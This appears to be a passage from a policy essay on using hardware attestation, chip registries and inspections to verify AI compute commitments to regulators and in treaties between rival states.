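There is a good case for using attestation now when the chips' owner mainly wants to be believed. A company that has promised a regulator to use certain servers only for answering queries can support that claim with attestation reports, which are easy to produce and quick to check. The reports would reveal if a team started a training job on the wrong machines or a supplier shipped chips to the wrong country. If the regulator waited for perfect hardware, it would have to keep relying on the company's own figures. Using attestation now would also show which measurements are useful before anyone builds them into chips.

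The opposing view is that a treaty between rivals needs hardware that doesn't exist yet. The chips' owner may be a state with the motive, laboratories and time to defeat today's TEEs, and a false report could be worse than none if it persuaded the other side to relax. Judging by the published evidence, this view is correct for any treaty that would rely mainly on attestation.

Registries and built-in checks are practical because a few companies make almost all advanced AI chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own production. If the new hardware takes until the early 2030s, the countries that want it may no longer be able to make others adopt it.

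The two views conflict less than they seem to, because many of the measures a treaty needs don't involve attestation. Inspections, seals and inventories need no new chips, so governments could begin with those while engineers work on FlexHEG or a similar design. Governments could also collect attestation reports from the start and use them to decide which servers to open first. A missing or inconsistent report would be a good reason to visit, but a valid one should not exempt a server from random selection.
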